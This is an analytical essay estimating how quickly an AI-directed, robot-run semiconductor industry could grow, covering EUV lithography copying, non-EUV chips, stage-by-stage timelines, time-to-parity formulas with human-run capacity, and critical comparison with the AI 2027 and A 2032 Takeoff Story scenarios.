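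China's experience suggests that a builder with money and skilled people could copy much of the chain within one or two decades, though the hardest tools take longest. The push for self-sufficiency that led to China's EUV prototype began around 2019, so if the prototype makes working chips in 2030, the effort will have taken about 11 years. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. Copying is easier partly because China knows that the method works, as Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters. Even with working chips from one prototype, China would still be far from having a factory that makes 100 reliable machines a year.

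An AI-run builder might do better than China if it could license the designs. China has had to work around export controls, without ASML's drawings or open access to ASML's suppliers. Cooperation can save years. The American carmaker Packard agreed to build Rolls-Royce's Merlin aircraft engine in September 1940 and, working from Rolls-Royce's drawings, had its first engines running about 11 months later. An EUV machine is much more complicated than an aircraft engine, though, and Zeiss's skills may be harder to write down. China also had the advantage of being able to recruit people who had worked on EUV for years, and Reuters' sources thought that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them.

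### Chips that need no EUV

A builder could also avoid the hardest tool to replicate by making chips with older processes. Most of a robot's chips are already made this way. Its main processor and the data-centre accelerators that support the robot normally aren't, but they could be.

Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, is a rough guide to what this would require, because TSMC makes it with a 7-nanometre process that uses no EUV. The table compares the A100 with the newer B200 for ten million robots that each need 1 PFLOP/s, Binder's central estimate. The A100 figures are based on the assumption that 60% of the chips on a wafer work.

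| | B200, made with EUV | A100, made without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 8-bit arithmetic | About 4 PFLOP/s | About 0.6 PFLOP/s |
| Accelerators needed | 2.7 million | 16 million |
| Wafers of processors | 170,000 | About 420,000 |
| Electricity for the servers | 4 GW | About 13 GW |

Avoiding EUV would therefore take about two and a half times as many processor wafers and three times as much electricity. Those increases are large but bearable, and newer designs on the same process could reduce them. But if each robot needed 100 PFLOP/s, the A100s would draw about 1,300 gigawatts, more than all the power stations in the United States can produce. Companies that train the most advanced AI models would also be at a serious disadvantage if they used older chips.

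Older processes remove only the need for EUV machines. A fab that uses them still needs a cleanroom, pure gases, photoresist, blank wafers, etching and deposition tools, and people or robots to install everything. It also needs more tools per wafer because of multi-patterning.

This route would not necessarily make growth faster either, since ASML plans to expand its output of immersion machines no faster than that of EUV machines, and both need Zeiss optics. But immersion machines are easier to copy, because they use glass lenses and don't need a vacuum or a tin plasma. Nikon already sells them, and China has begun to make them. If Chinese output doubled every year from five machines in 2026, it would reach 160 in 2031. A builder that wants high closure would probably do better to start with these machines than with EUV.

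### Redesigning the chain

People who expect very capable AI might reply that it could design chip tools with fewer special parts, which a smaller group of factories could make, instead of copying ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Companies developed today's chain to make good chips cheaply and had little reason to keep the number of suppliers low, so there may be simpler designs that nobody has pursued because they cost more.

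An industry could still grow quickly with some very inefficient designs. In the earlier two-industry example, growth barely slowed when a special machine took far more equipment to make than the others, but fell by more than two-thirds when the machine's only maker expanded slowly. A builder that wanted to grow quickly should therefore prefer an inefficient tool it could copy to an efficient one it had to wait for.

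Electron beams are an example of such a trade. They can draw very fine lines directly on a wafer, without a mask or EUV mirrors, but they are slow. If one simple machine took ten hours for each layer of a wafer, which is optimistic, it would take 2,300 of them to match an EUV machine that prints 230 wafers an hour. At $1 million each, an invented figure, they would cost $2.3 billion, almost eight times as much as the EUV machine, and they would need much more cleanroom space. That would ruin an ordinary chipmaker, but it might suit an industry that could build electron-beam machines and cleanrooms quickly.

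Past attempts to replace conventional lithography are discouraging. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a machine with thousands of parallel electron beams and went bankrupt in 2018. Canon sells a machine that needs much simpler optics because it stamps the pattern onto the wafer, and it delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024. Chipmakers have yet to adopt it for volume production of leading-edge processors, partly because the stamp touches the wafer and can cause defects. These efforts show that a promising principle can be far from a working production tool, but they had limited money and no help from advanced AI, so they don't show that the task is impossible.

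Some researchers are more optimistic about self-copying machines in general. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper by the engineer Alex Ellery, concludes that they are within reach. It cites RepRap, a 3D printer that can print copies of its own plastic parts, and describes early attempts to print motors and control electronics as well. Printing those parts would raise closure for simple machines. But Ellery has proposed vacuum tubes for the electronics, while a B200 contains about 200 billion transistors. Printed tubes might control a motor, but they couldn't run the AI that controls a skilled robot.

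There is little evidence that AI could design a chip industry with few suppliers. No public design for one exists, and any new process would need many rounds of test wafers before it worked well. Redesign seems more promising for the ordinary parts that have delayed chip tools, such as valves, pumps and power supplies. AI could reduce thousands of variants to a few standard ones that any good machine shop could make. Chip tools would still need testing with the new parts, but most of that testing wouldn't require inventing a new way to print chips.

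### A new toolmaker or a larger ASML

A builder that successfully copied ASML would still take many years to match its output. If AI cut China's 11 years to four, a builder that started in 2027 would produce its first ten EUV machines in 2031. ASML would be making about 240 a year by then if its output kept growing by 30% a year. Even if the newcomer doubled its output every year, it would need more than seven more years to catch up.

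A builder would probably get more EUV machines sooner by putting its AI systems, robots and money into ASML and Zeiss, which already have the designs, customers and trained staff, than by copying them. It would have stronger reasons to copy them if export controls cut it off from the two companies, or if they refused to expand despite guaranteed orders. It could also pay ASML for more machines now while developing a simpler tool for the 2030s.

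## A worked timeline from human-run to robot-run capacity

Combining the durations from the earlier sections gives a rough timeline for a robot-run chip industry. It is only illustrative, because several of the numbers are guesses. It starts when robots can do all the handwork that fabs and their suppliers need, and nobody knows when that will be. Binder remarks that AI able to do people's cognitive work might arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of delay in spreading it are small compared with that gap.

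### Adding up the stages

| Stage | Low, months | High, months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | 6 | 24 | Fast Chinese builders; typical Western ones |
| Component plants | 12 | 24 | Reducers and other robot parts |
| Expansion of toolmakers | 19 | 48 | Taiwanese crews' time for a whole fab; Zeiss's pace at Oberkochen |
| Fab building, until tools can move in | 15 | 29 | Taiwan's 19 months less four for installation; TSMC's third Arizona fab |
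| Tool delivery and installation | 7 | 22 | No queue; an 18-month wait plus four months' installation |
| Fab ramp to good yields | 12 | 24 | Past leading-edge fabs |

The low figure for component plants reflects Denain and Rivière's expectation that shortages of robot parts would start to ease noticeably only after about a year. The last two rows use Coleman's figures, which also appear in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*.

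The total depends heavily on how many stages run at the same time.

| Order of work | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage waits for the one before | 5.9 years | 14.3 years |
| Robots come first, then toolmakers and fab builders start together | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |
| Everything starts on the first day, with people doing the early work | 3.2 years | 7.8 years |

If each stage waits for the one before, saving a month in any stage shortens the total by a month. The toolmakers' expansion is the longest stage. If everything starts on the first day, only that expansion, tool delivery and the fab ramp determine the total. In the low case they take 19, 7 and 12 months, 38 in total. The robot factory could then open a year late without delaying the first chips. The high totals are probably too pessimistic, because they include a long queue for tools even after the toolmakers have expanded.

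A veteran analyst expects Terafab, a project with human crews, to take five to ten years to materialise, according to Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026). As a rough check, that overlaps with all three ranges, although Terafab is a much larger project than one fab.

An experienced company can be much faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due 15 to 20 months later, in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). TSMC already runs this process in other fabs, so it has less to learn, and it presumably expects to get the tools through existing orders or reserved capacity. Its date is also for the start of production, not the end of the ramp.

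### Three cases

The three cases below differ in which jobs robots do:

- **People keep the handwork.** AI plans the work and directs the crews.
- **Robots work only in fabs.** They build and maintain fabs, while people make the chip tools.
- **Robots work throughout the chain.** They also build and staff new plants for the toolmakers and their suppliers.

The number of EUV machines in use is a convenient measure of leading-edge capacity. Suppose the timeline starts with 560 machines in use and ASML making 110 a year, the rate it would reach at the end of 2028 under its plans. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about 68 a year at that rate (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

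The first two cases assume that ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year after 2028, which ASML has not promised. If robots work throughout the chain, ASML's output follows the same path until the first robot-built plants open, and then doubles every year. With the low durations, the first robots take a year, the toolmakers' new plants another 19 months, and assembly a few more months, for a total of about three years. With the high durations, the total is a little over six years, rounded to six in the table.

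| Years after the start | People keep the handwork, or robots work only in fabs | Robots throughout the chain, new plants after 3 years | Robots throughout the chain, new plants after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| 3 | 1,130 | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| 6 | 2,380 | 4,510 | 2,380 |
| 8 | 3,970 | 16,100 | 5,570 |

*EUV machines in use. Assumes that fabs scrap none.*

The first two cases share a column because robots that work only in fabs don't increase the supply of lithography machines. These robots would raise chip output if a shortage of cleanrooms or building crews were delaying tool installation, but otherwise they would mainly replace people. Human crews can already work on many fabs at once. TSMC had nearly 20 fab projects under way in October 2026 and expected its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production,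 cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

With tools ordered in advance, people could build, equip and ramp up the first new fab in 30 to 57 months. Waiting one to two years for the first robots would extend that to 42 to 81 months, so a company in a hurry would start with human crews and bring in robots as they arrived.

These assumptions allow at most 16,100 machines. At Dylan Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that many could support AI chips drawing 4,600 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity consumption today. Limited electricity supply or weaker demand might slow growth well before it reaches that number.

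### When robot-run capacity overtakes human-run capacity

Suppose there is one robot-run fab for every 100 human-run fabs of the same size. If robot-run capacity doubles every year and human-run capacity stands still, the two are equal after 6.6 years, because 2^6.6 is about 100. If human-run capacity also grows, it takes longer. Let a be the starting ratio of robot-run to human-run capacity, T the doubling time of robot-run capacity in years, and h the yearly growth of human-run capacity. The time to parity is:

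**t = ln(1/a) / (ln 2/T − ln(1 + h))**

With a = 0.01, T = 1 year and h = 14% (the rate SEMI expects for leading-edge capacity), this gives 4.605/(0.693 − 0.131), or 8.2 years.

| Yearly growth of human-run capacity | Robot-run capacity doubles every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 14% | 8.2 years | 13.9 years | 21.4 years |
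| 24% | 9.6 years | 18.6 years | 35.0 years |
| 30% | 10.7 years | 23.1 years | 54.7 years |

If both kinds of capacity doubled every two years, robot-run capacity would never catch up. A late date for parity can therefore mean that human-run industry is growing quickly, not that chips are scarce.

These times are for robot-run fabs that get all their new tools from robot-run toolmakers. In practice, human-run toolmakers would supply them too, much as the existing economy invests in the autonomous sector in Binder's formula. The next table adds a yearly transfer of tools and plant from the human-run side. A 5% transfer is enough to equip five new robot-run fabs each year for every 100 human-run ones.

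| Yearly transfer, as a share of human-run capacity | Robot-run capacity doubles every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 years | 21.4 years |
| 1% | 6.4 years | 13.6 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |

*Time to parity from a 1% start, with human-run capacity growing by 14% a year. Doubling times are without the transfer.*

Outside investment saves the most time when the robot-run side grows slowly on its own. A transfer of 5% a year cuts almost 14 years from the slower case but only four from the faster one.

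Parity could come even sooner if robots worked only in fabs. If every new EUV machine from year 3 went to a robot-run fab, those fabs would have half of all the machines when the total had doubled, less than three years later.

Robots could also take over existing fabs, which would require no new tools. Working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, about 2,500 robots could do the work of a fab's 3,000 employees. Preparing the robots for each type of tool and persuading chipmakers to trust them would take longer than supplying them.

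But fabs that got half or all of their tools from people would still depend on people, so parity between fabs is weak evidence of when the whole chain could run without human labour.

### Three meanings of dependence on human capacity

An industry can depend on human-run capacity because people do most of its work, because they do a few essential tasks, or because they made its machines. These dependencies end at different times and affect growth differently.

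The table gives rough end dates in years after the start of the clock.

| Kind of dependence | People keep the handwork | Robots work only in fabs | Robots work throughout the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the physical work | No end | 2–4 years in fabs and on their building sites; no end for the whole chain | 3–6 years |
| People do a few indispensable tasks | No end | No end | 4–8 years |
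| People made most of the machines in use | No end | No end | 6–9 years |

Robots could do most of the work in fabs in an estimated 2–4 years, which allows one to two years for the first robots and about as long again for trials and for making enough of them. They would still do less than half of the work in the whole chain. On the earlier rough estimates of the labour in a fab and its chip tools, if people made only the tools, they would still do 65–71% of the manual work behind each new fab. If there were also four working fabs for every new one, and robots did all the jobs in them, people's share would still be 54–64%. The toolmakers' robot-run plants take three to six years to open. When robots work throughout the chain, people's share falls below half soon after those plants open.

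**A few indispensable tasks.** Robots are assumed to be able to do all the handwork from the start, but they still have to be deployed at every supplier. The range of 4–8 years includes one to two years for customers to approve parts and materials from the last plants to change over. This row is the least certain because one forgotten supplier of valves or photoresist could keep the whole supply chain dependent on people.

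The assumption could also be wrong. If people keep one task in 20, Binder's limit is 20 times the starting level. In the faster whole-chain case, the number of EUV machines reaches that level between years 7 and 8. A remaining task that anyone could learn would hardly slow growth before then, but one that only scarce specialists can do could slow it from the first wave of new plants.

Suppose ASML's human-run lines keep growing by 30% a year, and robots make only the machines beyond that. If the new plants open after three years, robots will have made half of the EUV machines in use by about year 6 and nine-tenths by about year 10. If the plants open after six years, robots will reach those shares by roughly years 9 and 13.

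This dependence affects growth the least, because an EUV machine can print wafers long after its makers have left, as long as someone can repair it. It would matter more if people suddenly stopped supplying the autonomous sector, which would then have to make spare parts for thousands of machines it had not built.

### Two published scenarios

*AI 2027*, a story about superintelligent AI, describes a much faster handover. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories in 2028. People who have lost other jobs work there, and an AI directs every detail of construction through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. By late 2029, people realise that they are obsolete, although a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of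 the scenario, has most of the economy automated by about 2029.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, above the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a jump in demand. The scenario reaches that rate within about a year, but with a superintelligence in charge instead of human managers.

The scenario puts the robot economy's doubling time at about a year if it were fully autonomous, and less with trade. With a one-year doubling time, growing from 1% of human-run capacity to parity in the 18 months between mid-2028 and late 2029 would require a transfer of about 37% of human-run capacity a year, even if human-run capacity stayed constant. Converting car factories might provide some of that capacity for making robots. The scenario's account of the robot economy covers factories, mining equipment and solar panels, but not how to get more lithography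 machines. Its dates are therefore more useful for robots than for leading-edge chips.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by the LessWrong writer romeo (2025), is a slower scenario that deals directly with chipmaking. In it, China makes 100 million robots a year by 2032 and uses robots heavily in construction. In one branch, China is also using robots to build and run fabs by early 2034. Its output of AI chips has doubled every year since 2031, while Western output has grown by about 60% a year.

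The gap between those rates is fairly small given such a large difference in robots. At 60% a year, output doubles in about 18 months. The comparison adjusts for chip quality, so part of the growth comes from better chips rather than more wafers. In the story, Chinese lithography also catches up with the West, so robots are not the only reason for China's faster growth.

romeo wrote the scenario over three Sundays and later decided, after talking to experts, that its dates for Chinese lithography were probably too early. It gives no date for when chipmaking stops needing people. But its order of events resembles the whole-chain case above. Robots become plentiful first, and chip output speeds up only after lithography does too.
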